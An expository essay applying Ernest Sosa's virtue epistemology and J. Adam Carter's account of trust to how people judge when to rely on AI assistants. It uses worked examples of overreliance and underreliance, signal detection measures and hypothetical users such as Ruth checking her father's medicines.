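# Competence and metacompetence in trusting AI assistants

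## Competence, metacompetence, trust and reliance: the basic ideas

Competence is the ability to succeed at some kind of task. Metacompetence is the ability to judge when that competence will lead to success. A person can have one without the other, and so can an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions in ordinary language. The difference matters to anyone deciding which of an assistant's answers to act on.

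Suppose that Maria and Tom each keep the books for a small shop. They ask the same assistant the same questions and get the same answers. Most of the answers are good, including clear letters to suppliers and accurate explanations of accounting terms, but the assistant often gives last year's figure for current tax rates. Maria has noticed that it handles this kind of question badly, so she looks the rates up herself. Tom hasn't noticed, and he copies every figure into his tax return.

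Philosophers define the two abilities a little more precisely. A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough at a kind of task, when in suitable condition and circumstances. A good driver keeps her skill while she is asleep, and losing control on black ice doesn't count against it, because nobody could control a car there. She shows metacompetence when she sees the ice and leaves the car at home. The terms belong to virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities of the knower, and above all to Ernest Sosa. In an interview with Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, Sosa compared the knower to a hunting archer, who has to both shoot well and choose her shots well. With questions, choosing well sometimes means suspending judgement, which is declining to answer or to form a belief because one doesn't know enough.

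### Four things that "trusting AI" runs together

An assistant's average accuracy over all the questions people ask it can hide large differences between kinds of question. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), described the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on some that look easier, such as counting the objects in a picture. A failure domain is a class of tasks or inputs that someone can describe, such as questions about current tax rates, on which the system is much less accurate than its average.

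A separate question is whether the assistant's own signals show where it is reliable. An assistant might attach a confidence to each answer or decline some questions. Its confidence is well calibrated if it matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers marked "70% confident" are right. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, simulated one well-calibrated assistant and one overconfident one. For the first, they drew a confidence between 50% and 95% for each question and made the answer right with that probability. For the second, they drew the displayed confidences in the same way but gave the answers a lower chance of being right. An overconfident assistant like this can still be right more often than not (theirs was right 64% of the time), but its users lose a usable sign of which answers to doubt.

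The user also has their own level of skill at the task. Srinivasan and Thomason measured this by having people answer before they saw any advice. Laypeople got 67% of the science questions right, and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right.

Finally, the user needs to be able to tell when to accept an answer. Skill at the task may not bring this ability. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they used advice, in the five datasets that allowed the comparison. The ability also doesn't always require such skill. Maria can tell that she shouldn't accept the assistant's answer about the current tax rate without knowing the rate herself, as long as she knows the assistant is unreliable on current rates.

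Calling this last ability the user's metacompetence is an interpretation, because the experimenters measured what people did with advice and were not testing a theory of knowledge.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Researchers on automation distinguish between trusting a source and acting on what it says, which are nearly the same thing in everyday speech. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether people act on the source's answer.

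Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See pointed out that an operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. People also rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as to save time or to find out what a system can do, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) noted in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. So a warning that lowers scores on a trust questionnaire may not change how people behave.

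Trust can also be accurate on average without helping a person judge a particular answer. If Tom believes his assistant is right 80% of the time, and it is, his trust is perfectly calibrated overall, but he still doesn't know which answers to doubt. His trust lacks what Lee and See called "functional specificity", the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of a system's separate functions instead of the system as a whole.

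### Counting the two errors

A user can go wrong with an assistant in two ways, and each has a simple measure:

- Overreliance is the number of wrong answers the user accepts, divided by all the wrong answers.
- Underreliance is the number of right answers the user rejects, divided by all the right answers.

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting an assistant's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and underreliance is the share of right answers that they reject. If an assistant is usually right, a small rise in underreliance can therefore add more mistaken decisions than a large fall in overreliance removes.

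Both errors predate chatbots. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew didn't intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Studies count reliance in different ways, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Srinivasan and Thomason looked only at questions on which the user's first answer differed from the assistant's, and measured how often the user switched. They left out the other questions because a user who already had the same wrong answer was not led to it by the assistant, as when Tom would have written down last year's rate anyway. Reliance on chatbots is also harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argued, a long reply may be partly right, and a conversation can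 influence a user over many turns with no clear moment of acceptance. The two ratios work best where an answer is clearly right or wrong and the user clearly accepts or rejects it.

Automation bias, a related idea, is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that result. In the simulated flights she describes, participants watched gauges while an automated aid announced problems. Obeying an announcement that the gauges contradicted was an error of commission. Overlooking a gauge in the red zone because the aid had not announced a problem was an error of omission. Both errors can also occur when someone asks an AI assistant to check a contract. Striking out a harmless clause because the assistant flagged it, despite the clause's plain wording,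 is an error of commission. Signing a contract with a ruinous clause that the assistant did not flag is an error of omission.

Overreliance does not always come from automation bias. A user who has no contrary evidence, and no reason to look for any, may reasonably accept a wrong answer.

### A hundred answers

In a constructed example, an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, and rejects the rest. If a good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, the user has made 72 + 4 = 76 good decisions.

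Now the user reads a general warning that errors are possible, with no indication of where. The user becomes warier and accepts 60 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Overreliance falls from 80% to 60%, but good decisions also fall, to 68 (60 right answers accepted plus 8 wrong ones rejected), because the user now rejects 20 right answers instead of 8.

Suppose instead that the user learns where the assistant tends to fail. Of the 100 questions, 20 belong to a failure domain in which the assistant gets only 8 right. It gets 72 of the other 80 right. The user rejects every answer in the failure domain and accepts the rest. This means accepting 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. With the 12 wrong answers rejected in the failure domain, the user makes 84 good decisions.

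| What the user does | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Good decisions | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 72 | 16 | 76 | 80% | 10% |
| After a general warning | 60 | 12 | 68 | 60% | 25% |
| After learning where the errors lie | 72 | 8 | 84 | 40% | 10% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0% |

The general warning made the user more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. Knowing the domain where the assistant fails changed which answers the user rejected. Lower trust and better discrimination between right and wrong answers are therefore different outcomes, though both reduce overreliance.

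Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures discrimination and response bias separately, and Berger and colleagues applied it to AI advice. H is the share of right answers that a user accepts, F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and z is the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Response bias, the general readiness to accept or reject, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a negative c means the user leans towards accepting. Before the warning, the user in the example has a d′ of 0.44 and a c of −1.06. After the general warning, d′ is almost unchanged at 0.42, while c has moved to −0.46. The user who knows the failure domain is nearly as cautious as the warned user, with a c of −0.51, but has a d′ of 1.53.

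Measuring accuracy alone can also miss this kind of change. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants were about equally accurate with different designs of an AI aid, but designs that gave a recommendation first made them act on less evidence.

The last row of the table is a problem for the usual definitions, because a user who accepts everything has an overreliance rate of 100%, the worst possible, and still makes more good decisions than the user who began at 76. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected to the usual definition of appropriate reliance on similar grounds. Under that definition, an acceptance counts as appropriate or not depending on whether the answer turned out to be right, but the user could only base the decision on how likely it was to be right. If Tom has no way to tell good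 answers from bad, and no better source, then accepting all of them is his best policy. His overreliance rate reflects what he doesn't know, and more willpower would not improve it.

Guo and colleagues proposed splitting the loss into two parts. They compare a real user with an ideal one who has the same information and accepts the same number of answers. The real user's loss against this ideal comes from accepting the wrong answers, and any remaining loss comes from accepting too many or too few. By a rough version of this calculation, an ideal user who knew the failure domain but had to accept 88 answers, as the unwarned user did, would average 82.4 good decisions. So of the 8 good decisions that separate 76 from 84, accepting too many answers accounts for only 1.6, and poor discrimination accounts for the other 6.4.

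A general warning can still be useful. The score of 68 counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally bad. The warning led the user to reject 12 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, so it does more good than harm when accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it easily would be with a wrong dose of medicine.

Much also depends on what "reject" means in practice. If it means looking the matter up, and the lookup always succeeds, the warned user goes from 84 correct answers to 88 but needs 28 lookups instead of 12. The user who knows the failure domain ends with 92 correct answers after 20 lookups.

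## Sosa's theory of knowing one's own reliability

In the example of the hundred answers, the user who knew the failure domain did best because they made better choices about which answers to accept. Ernest Sosa's virtue epistemology includes a detailed account of this kind of choice. He developed it over four decades to explain human knowledge, and many of his examples come from sport and hunting, where shooting well is easy to distinguish from choosing a good shot to take.

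### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa begins with attempts of any kind. An attempt is accurate if it reaches its aim, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit.

An attempt can be both accurate and adroit without being apt. In his review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*, Greco describes an archer who shoots skilfully at a target. A gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and it hits only because another gust blows it back. The archer showed skill and the arrow hit, but the skill doesn't explain the hit, so the shot wasn't apt.

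Sosa treats a judgement as an attempt to get something right, so a belief, like any other attempt, can succeed by luck. Suppose a clock has kept good time for years but stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Someone reads it carefully and concludes that it is ten past nine, which it is. She read the clock competently, but her belief is true only by coincidence. Most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. Sosa can explain why, because on his theory knowledge requires at least an apt belief, one that is true because the believer is competent.

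Aptness measures only how good an attempt is as an attempt. As Sosa told Marshall, an assassin's shot can be outstanding archery and also a horrible murder. Similarly, a person can fully know something that wasn't worth finding out.

### The three parts of a complete competence

Sosa needs an account of what a competence includes in order to say that someone succeeded "because competent". He divides it into seat, shape and situation. His usual example, which Carter quotes in full in *De Minimis Normativism*, is driving. The seat is the skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps even when asleep. Her shape is her present condition, such as being awake, sober and alert. Her situation includes having control of a vehicle, on a decent road surface, in adequate light. A driver with all three has the complete competence, and only a success that comes from a complete competence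 is apt.

The same division applies to answering questions. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, wrote that a person deciding whether to answer must assess her skill with that sort of question, whether she is currently in shape to use it, and her situation, such as the lighting and her distance from the object. This assessment can be quick and unconscious.

How reliable someone must be to count as skilled depends on the activity. As Carter explains, a basketball player who makes just under half of his free throws lacks skill at free throws, but a batter who hit baseballs at that rate would easily count as skilled. The right conditions for performing also depend on the activity. A golfer isn't properly situated in a storm, but a salmon fisher can be. Sosa thinks these standards come from what people value in each activity.

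### Choosing the shot

An archer in a competition has to shoot when her turn comes, but a hunter can wait for a better shot. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa described how the risk that his hunter, Diana, should accept depends on the state of the hunt. With one arrow left and plenty of game nearby, a long shot is a bad choice. If she takes it anyway, drunk and in the dark, and still hits through sheer skill, her shot is apt but poorly chosen.

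In a less dramatic case, a basketball player shoots from just inside the range where she is reliable. She scores, and her shot is apt. But she doesn't know where her range ends, and would have taken the same shot from a step further back, where she is not reliable enough. She has the competence to score from where she stood but lacks the metacompetence to know that she has it.

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa called a performance fully apt if it is "guided to aptness through the agent's reflectively apt risk assessment". That is, the agent competently and correctly judges that the attempt would be apt, and makes it because of that judgement. To show why the last condition matters, Carter imagines the basketball player Stephen Curry practising free throws late at night as his muscles tire. Curry has learned to recognise the point at which fatigue will spoil his form, and he correctly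 judges that he hasn't reached it. He then flips a coin to decide whether to shoot, gets heads, and scores. The shot is apt, and he knew beforehand that it would be, but it isn't fully apt because he shot on the basis of the coin toss rather than his judgement.

The hunter's aim is to shoot if and only if the shot would be apt. She can fall short by taking shots that are too risky or by passing up shots she would have made. Sosa pointed out to Marshall that an archer who only shot from a foot away would be very reliable but not very impressive.

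### Holding fire

Sosa thinks that suspending judgement, the counterpart of holding fire, consists in an intention neither to affirm nor to deny. Since that intention concerns one's own believing, suspension belongs to the second level, along with the choice of shots. He argued that merely lacking a belief either way, which would involve no view of oneself, isn't enough. A person who is still making up her mind lacks a belief, but she hasn't yet settled on leaving the question open. A person who has settled on that goes on suspending judgement after she stops thinking about the question. A critic could reply that the undecided person has suspended judgement for the time being. Sosa accepts that there is such a provisional kind, but he thinks it also consists in an intention neither to affirm nor to deny.

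The intention need not be conscious. A driver deep in conversation brakes at a red light on purpose without noticing she is doing it, because she follows a general policy of stopping at red lights. Someone can follow a policy about which questions to leave open in the same way.

Sosa also makes a weaker point about when suspension is justified, which a reader may accept without accepting this account of what suspension is. Suspending judgement avoids the risk of a mistake but gives up the chance of reaching the truth. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the person is to answer correctly, which is partly a fact about her. For example, if a doctor has been awake for thirty hours, her tiredness is no evidence about what is wrong with the patient, but it is a good reason to hold back a diagnosis. So some reasons for judging or not judging don't bear on the question itself.

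### Animal knowledge, reflective knowledge and knowing full well

Sosa uses the two levels to grade knowledge:

- Animal knowledge is apt belief. The believer gets it right through competence and needs no view about how reliable she is.
- Reflective knowledge is animal knowledge together with an apt belief that the original belief is apt.
- Knowing full well is reflective knowledge in which the belief about one's own reliability guides the original belief.

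Sosa illustrates the lowest grade of knowledge with an eye test. Near the bottom of the chart he is no longer sure whether a letter is an E or an F, but the technician wants an answer, so he guesses. Suppose that, unknown to him, he gets that line right every year. His answers are apt, and Sosa counts them as a modest sort of animal knowledge. They aren't reflective knowledge, because he doesn't know that his eyes are that good.

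These definitions took a long time to settle, and *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, traces the changes. In his 1991 book, reflective knowledge was animal knowledge plus a view of one's own faculties as reliable, and it mattered a good deal that this view was broadly coherent. In 2007 he brought in the comparison with archery and gave coherence a smaller role. Writing K for animal knowledge and K⁺ for reflective knowledge, he now had a formula:

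K⁺p ↔ KKp

A person has reflective knowledge that p exactly when she has animal knowledge that she has animal knowledge that p. But someone can have both pieces of animal knowledge without either affecting the other, as Curry does in the coin case. From 2009 Sosa therefore stressed guidance, and his 2011 book was titled *Knowing Full Well*.

*Judgment and Agency* then divided belief into two kinds. Some beliefs just guide behaviour, such as a person's sense of where the furniture is as she crosses a room. Others are judgements, in which a person aims at what Sosa calls aptness as well as at truth. An oncologist giving a diagnosis, for example, tries to be right through her expertise, while a quiz contestant who has no idea of the answer tries to be right but is only guessing. The book redefined knowing full well as apt judgement. Greco wonders whether ordinary human knowledge usually involves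 such a complicated aim, and when in a person's development it would appear. His worry is fair, since a child can surely know where her shoes are without trying to be right in any particular way.

*Epistemic Explanations* kept most of this. Its main additions concern how much a person can leave unchecked and still know full well.

### What a performer may take for granted

Nobody can check everything that might go wrong. Carter illustrates this with another story about Curry, who is alone in an arena at midnight and about to try for his 113th free throw in a row. Outside, a beaver has almost gnawed through a utility pole. One more bite on the left side will bring down the power lines and put out the lights, and Curry misses more shots than he makes in the dark. The beaver bites on the right side instead, the lights stay on, and Curry scores. On Sosa's view this shot is fully apt, even though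 Curry knew nothing about the beaver. If he had been just as unaware that his muscles were about to give out, his shot would have been apt but not fully apt.

Sosa explains this by treating working lights as a background condition, which is something that must be true for the performer's skill, shape and situation to be in place. The performer doesn't have to know that background conditions hold, and it doesn't matter if they could easily have failed. She may assume them by default unless something indicates otherwise. Sosa also has a version with a baseball fielder under floodlights. According to *Sosa on scepticism and the background*, he thinks the fielder would be negligent to worry about the lights, because she would concentrate less on the catch.

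This idea led Sosa to change his mind about a well-known kind of case. In *Replies to My Critics*, Sosa (2010) discussed someone looking at a red surface in white light. A hidden jokester controls the surface and the lamp, and could just as easily have shown her a white surface in red light, which would have looked the same. Sosa held that she has animal knowledge that the surface is red, since her colour vision is working in good light. He denied that she has reflective knowledge, because she would have trusted her eyes in the same way if the light had been bad. He gave the same verdict on a driver who happens to look at the one real barn in a district full of barn façades.

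Two of his critics, Miguel Ángel Fernández and Jonathan Kvanvig, asked why the danger of bad light should undermine what the viewer knows about her own reliability if it doesn't undermine what she knows about the surface. Sosa replied that good light is part of having working colour vision, so she has working colour vision as long as the light is in fact good. He added that judging whether one's vision can be trusted is a different task, and that a person who gives the same answer in good light and bad isn't really doing it.

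By 2021 he had largely given this up. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* reports that the driver among the façades now has reflective knowledge as well, because she may assume that background conditions are normal. People in such cases still lack a further grade that Sosa calls secure knowledge, which requires the relevant competences to be safely in place. Greco describes Sosa's example of Simone, a fighter pilot on a real mission who might easily have been in a flight simulator without noticing. She knows full well that she is flying but lacks secure knowledge of it.

 

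In 2010, Sosa didn't count trusting one's eyes by default as knowing one's own reliability. On his later view it can count, as long as the thing that might have gone wrong was only a background condition. The revision makes a great deal depend on which conditions are background conditions, and Carter, who has also extended the framework to trust, argues that Sosa's test can't distinguish them from the others. Normal air pressure must hold for a player to be in proper shape, which makes it a background condition that she may ignore. But a drop in air pressure can also stiffen her joints, and stiff joints are the sort of thing Sosa expects her to notice. Greco's objection is that earlier virtue epistemologists already allowed people to know things without checking the background, so he doubts that requiring them to make assumptions about it explains anything more.

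### Is reflection any better than what it checks?

Hilary Kornblith, a persistent critic of Sosa, denies that reflection has any special standing. People also learn by consulting others, but nobody concludes that "consultative knowledge" is a separate kind of knowledge. If every way of arriving at a belief produced its own kind of knowledge, there would be far too many kinds.

Kornblith also doubts that reflection makes beliefs more accurate. People are bad at identifying what caused their beliefs. For example, the colours of a politician's campaign materials can affect how trustworthy the politician seems, but voters who reflect on their opinion don't discover this. They come up with respectable reasons for what they already thought, so reflection may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

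Sosa's answer about consultation, given in *The Value of Reflection* (Grimm 2014), is that a person still has to decide, by reflecting, how much weight to give what she learns from others in light of everything else she knows. That is a good reason to think that the final judgment comes from reflection, but it doesn't show that reflection produces a different kind of knowledge.

The evidence on whether reflection improves accuracy is mixed. Gagné and Smith found in 1962 that people solved problems better when they put their reasoning into words. Sosa's definitions also partly answer this objection, because reflective knowledge requires a competent judgement about one's own reliability. People who reflect badly on a subject therefore don't have reflective knowledge there. Kornblith's evidence would then show that reflective knowledge is rarer than Sosa supposes, which is a real problem for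 a theory of ordinary human knowledge, but it wouldn't show that reflective knowledge is useless to those who have it. People can also learn their limits without looking inward. The basketball player can find out where her range ends by counting her hits and misses.

Grimm raises a related doubt. Suppose he sees with his excellent eyesight that the neighbour's dog is in the yard, then learns at a laboratory that his eyesight is excellent. His belief about the dog is no more reliable than before. This seems right about that one belief, but it overlooks the benefit across many judgements. Someone who knows how far she can see will trust her eyes about a dog in the yard but not about one on a distant hill, and so will avoid mistakes she would otherwise make.

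### The threat of a regress

Sosa often defends reflective knowledge by imagining a person who asks herself whether she knows something and can only answer "maybe". Her belief fits poorly with her uncertainty about whether it is knowledge, and she needs reasons to think its source is reliable. Grimm asks why the demand should stop there. If she needs reasons to trust her eyesight, she presumably also needs reasons to trust the research that told her it was good, and then reasons to trust those reasons.

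Sosa has offered several answers to this problem. In reply to Barry Stroud, he argued that a person who is convinced that perception is reliable can't coherently go on wondering whether it is. Grimm objects that the same reasoning applies equally to the original belief. A person convinced that the dog is in the yard could refuse to wonder whether it is, and we would call that dogmatism. In conversation with Grimm, Sosa preferred to say that people can't have a duty to do what they can't do, and that human minds can manage only a few levels of thoughts about thoughts. Grimm replies that a perfect mind, such as God's, would then have to keep reflecting forever. Sosa has also long argued that people may use their faculties to establish that those same faculties are reliable. He thinks this circularity is harmless if the faculties are in fact reliable.

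None of these replies would satisfy a determined sceptic. But the regress starts only if every belief must have a defence, and Sosa says that people can properly trust their everyday beliefs without reflective knowledge. The claim about performance doesn't depend on that requirement either. A hunter who picks her shots well will bring home more game than an equally good archer who doesn't, whether or not anyone has assessed how she picks them.

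### The tomato thrower

In 2015 Sosa held that full aptness is the fully desirable status for any performance. Christoph Kelp and co-authors argued in 2017 that this can't be right, given how Sosa defined full aptness. They imagine two equally good basketball players who shoot from the same spot, each having correctly judged that he is within range. Both score, but an angry fan throws a tomato at one of the players, who would have missed if a spectator hadn't happened to stand up and block it.

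On their reading of Sosa, if a shot could easily have gone wrong, the player can't have aptly judged that it would be apt. The targeted player's shot could very easily have gone wrong, so it isn't fully apt. Yet it seems as good as a shot can be, since no coach would find fault with it or judge the other player's shot better.

As a repair, Kelp and co-authors suggest that a performer should have to watch for a risk only if watching makes her better overall, counting both how often she succeeds and how much she gets done, and the improvement is worth the trouble. Learning one's range passes this test easily. Turning round before every shot to look for tomatoes fails it, and so does walking round every barn to see whether it has a back. The driver among the façades would then know full well that she is looking at a barn, which is a problem for Sosa because he had used her case to show the opposite.

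Sosa's later work comes close to accepting both results. His theory of background conditions would seem to excuse the player from thinking about tomatoes, and by 2021 he grants that the driver has reflective knowledge. But he and Kelp and co-authors still explain differently which risks a person may ignore, and the explanation from Kelp and co-authors looks more useful. It depends on how often a problem arises and how much effort it takes to check, so it can also deal with Carter's example of air pressure. It also allows the answer to vary with a person's situation, since someone who worked every day among barn façades would have good reason to start looking behind them.

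### Two levels without two kinds of knowledge

Henderson and Horgan (2013), in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, reject Sosa's division of knowledge into kinds but keep most of what he says about performance. They distinguish the ability to form true beliefs from sensitivity to the risk of error, and they argue that a belief formed with no such sensitivity isn't knowledge of any kind. That leaves no purely animal grade of knowledge for reflection to improve on. On their view, a person who also comes to believe, correctly, that she is reliable learns another fact but doesn't know the original fact in a better way.

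Their main example is a biologist identifying birds in an Appalachian forest. She glimpses one and is inclined to call it a pine grosbeak, but holds back because that species would be very odd in that kind of forest. She identifies another as a summer tanager without hesitating. Her training has made her cautious when she should be, and she never forms a belief about her own reliability.

On this view, metacompetence doesn't require any belief about oneself. The hunter still has to both choose and take her shots, and she still has to be sensitive to seat, shape and situation. Kornblith's evidence about introspection matters much less, because the biologist isn't introspecting. There is also no regress, because her caution isn't a further belief that needs defending.

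How one tests for metacompetence also depends on what it is. If it consists of beliefs about one's own reliability, one can ask people what they believe, but if it is a sensitivity to risk, one has to check whether they hold back more often when they would have been wrong. The two tests can give different results. In the coin example, Curry could describe his limits exactly but ignored what he knew. Henderson and Horgan imagine the reverse, a student whose teachers scoff at her bad inferences and seldom explain why they are bad. She develops a good sense of which inferences are risky but often can't say why.

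## Applying the distinction to people who rely on AI assistants

A person using an AI assistant has to choose which answers to accept, much as Sosa's hunter has to choose which shots to take. Carter treats trusting someone as an attempt that, like a shot, can succeed or fail and can show more or less skill. He was writing about trust between people, so applying his account to AI assistants is an interpretation, and some philosophers would reject it.

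### Trust as an attempt

On Carter's account, to trust someone is to hope, at some real risk to oneself, that they will take care of something as entrusted. The trust succeeds if they do, as when a mother trusts a neighbour to collect her son from school and the neighbour collects him.

Foolish trust sometimes succeeds, just as a poor chess player sometimes wins. Carter describes several ways of trusting badly. A naive person sees goodwill where there is none, while a cynic distrusts people who would easily have done what they were trusted to do. Someone may also overlook how much he stands to lose, or how much the other person would gain by betraying him.

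A person is competent at trusting if her trust succeeds reliably enough when she is in proper shape and properly situated. Being in proper shape means that her mind is working normally and that nobody has tricked or forced her into trusting. If an impostor poses as a doctor so well that even the most cautious patient would believe him, believing him doesn't count against her competence. Being properly situated means that the risk, and the effort and skill the task demands of the person she trusts, are within normal bounds. Someone who lends sensibly to her friends is still competent if one of them runs off with a fortune.

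Carter uses three cases to separate the levels of trust. In one, Inspector Pazzi is hunting an art thief and relies on a museum curator, Dr. Fell, who has always been trustworthy. Pazzi doesn't know that the thief is Fell's lover. Fell flips a coin to decide whether to help Pazzi, and it lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi chose his helper sensibly and got the help he wanted, but only because of the coin, so his trust wasn't apt.

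Mr. X has read some self-help books and thinks he is a charismatic dealmaker. He confides an ordinary piece of information to Mrs. Y, who keeps it to herself. Carter allows that this trust may be apt, because the stakes were normal and Mr. X is reliable enough at trusting people in such cases. But Mr. X overestimates his influence over people and doesn't know where his competence in trusting ends, so he would just as readily have told her a secret worth a fortune to her.

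Sherlock does know that trusting Mrs. Hudson with an important task would be apt, because he has judged the matter correctly and competently. But he is a little bored with life, so he lets a coin decide whether to trust her, as Curry did with his free throw. He ends up trusting her, she carries out the task, and his trust is apt.

Carter calls trust "convictive", his version of Sosa's full aptness, when it is apt and the truster's own assessment of risk guided her to it. She assesses the risk that her trust would not be apt, which is different from the risk of being let down. A woman who only trusts her sister may seldom be let down and still have no idea how well she judges other people.

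### Ruth and her father's medicines

In a hypothetical example, Ruth looks after her elderly father and asks an assistant about his medicines. The assistant is reliable on what common medicines are for and how to take them, but it is often wrong about whether two medicines are safe to take together. Ruth has managed her father's tablets for years, and she would usually notice if an answer on an everyday matter were nonsense.

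She asks whether he should take a new tablet with food. The assistant confuses the tablet with another medicine that has a similar name and answers yes, which happens to be right for both medicines. Ruth had good grounds for trusting the assistant with this kind of question but, as with Pazzi, her trust succeeded by luck.

Now suppose there was no confusion. Ruth asks the same question, the assistant gives the right answer because it is reliable on such questions, and she accepts it. Her trust is apt. But she believes she would notice any wrong answer about medicines. She would have believed the assistant just as readily if it had said the tablet was safe with her father's blood thinner, because right and wrong answers to that question look equally plausible to her. Like Mr. X, she has overestimated her ability.

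In another version of the example, Ruth correctly judges that she can rely on the assistant for the question about food but not for the one about the blood thinner. But the pharmacy has closed, and she has decided to do whatever the assistant says. She accepts its answer about food, and would have accepted its answer about the blood thinner too. Like Sherlock, she doesn't base her decision on her judgement.

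Finally, suppose that Ruth accepts the answer about food because she judges that she can trust the assistant with it, but she would have rung a pharmacist about the blood thinner. Her trust is then the counterpart of convictive trust.

In every version, Ruth asks the same question, gets the right answer and accepts it, so an observer who saw only that exchange couldn't tell the versions apart. A quiz about the assistant's weaknesses might identify the overconfident Ruth, but the Ruth who has given up for the night would pass it as easily as the Ruth who acts on what she knows. To tell those two apart, an experimenter would have to see how each handles the question about the blood thinner.

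Ruth's metacompetence is her ability to judge when her own trusting will succeed. Knowing that the assistant is weak on combinations of medicines helps her judge this, but it isn't the same as being able to judge it. A pharmacist who knew the same fact could still make good use of the assistant's answers on combinations, because she would recognise most of the bad ones. Ruth can't, so she should set different limits on when she trusts the assistant.

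Ruth also has to recognise when she is asking a question about combinations. Whether her father can have a glass of wine with dinner may be one, though it may not feel like it. And she has to notice when she is too tired, or too keen on a particular answer, to judge well. But she might manage without a list of the assistant's weaknesses if experience had made her wary of the right questions, as training did for Henderson and Horgan's biologist.

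### Whose self-knowledge?

In *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study*, Muntean (2019) extended Carter's account to artificial agents but applied its second level to the agent. In Muntean's version, a person has better reason to trust an agent if the agent can assess its own confidence and correct its own model of the world. Muntean presents this as Carter's condition, but in Carter's definition the person who trusts assesses the risk. An assistant that attached an accurate confidence level to every answer about medicines would meet much of Muntean's requirement, even if Ruth ignored those levels.

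Karen Jones's work on trustworthiness suggests how the two kinds of self-knowledge fit together. In a 2012 article, which Carter discusses, she described "rich trustworthiness". Richly trustworthy people are competent in a range of matters and responsive to those who depend on them in those matters. They also have a reliable grasp of where their competence lies and can signal it to others, as a family doctor does when she tells a patient that his question is one for a cardiologist. Carter adds that people who trust need something similar, a reliable grasp of where they trust competently.

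Jones was writing about people, but her idea is also a useful standard for assistants. An assistant that is usually right but attaches the same disclaimer to every answer doesn't help Ruth decide when to ring the pharmacist. To signal its limits accurately, an assistant also needs some record of where they are. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) states that even the most advanced models often misjudge the limits of their factual knowledge.

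### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers distinguish trusting from merely relying, by which they mean depending on someone or something to behave in a certain way. This sense of relying is broader than the behaviour that experimenters record. In Katherine Hawley's example, if a friend who agreed to look after a precious vase carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology, but it would be silly to demand one from a shelf that collapsed and broke the vase. For Annette Baier, trust depends on another person's goodwill and not just their dependable habits. On such a view, Ruth can rely on her assistant, but if she trusts it she has misunderstood what it is. Jones's early work left a little more room, since she wrote in 1996 that people can merely rely on machinery, but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

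Pritchard (2026) argued in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that people can't properly trust current AI systems the way they trust one another. He held that an informant deserves that kind of trust only if she presents what she believes to be true. He borrowed an example from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution very well without believing any of it. Her pupils can rely on what she says, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out. Unlike the teacher, he thought, a generative AI system can't believe or disbelieve its output, because it doesn't understand it. He compared such a system to a thermometer, but acknowledged that some researchers disagree about whether these systems understand anything.

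Others think that trust can apply to machines. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) discussed several replies to the charge that trusting a machine is a "category error". One is that people can trust an assistant indirectly, by trusting those who built or tested it. Another is that many people feel that they trust an AI system, even when they know it has no motives, and that this leaves them vulnerable to misuse of the technology. The paper also argued that mere reliance requires regular, predictable behaviour, which AI systems often lack. That last argument seems the weakest, because farmers rely on rain without trusting it, even though the weather is unpredictable.

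The distinction between the two levels may not depend on settling this dispute. Even if "rely on" replaces "trust" throughout Ruth's story, she could still rely on the assistant successfully either by luck or because she judged the risk well. Carter might resist the substitution, because he thinks reliance succeeds or fails purely by what the person or thing relied on does, while the success of mature trust depends partly on whether the truster chose well. But a climber can also choose well or badly which ropes to rely on, and a good climber aims to choose well. The substitution does leave out betrayal and goodwill. Much of the skill of trusting people lies in reading their motives, and that skill may be of little use with an assistant, though it still applies to the company that makes it.

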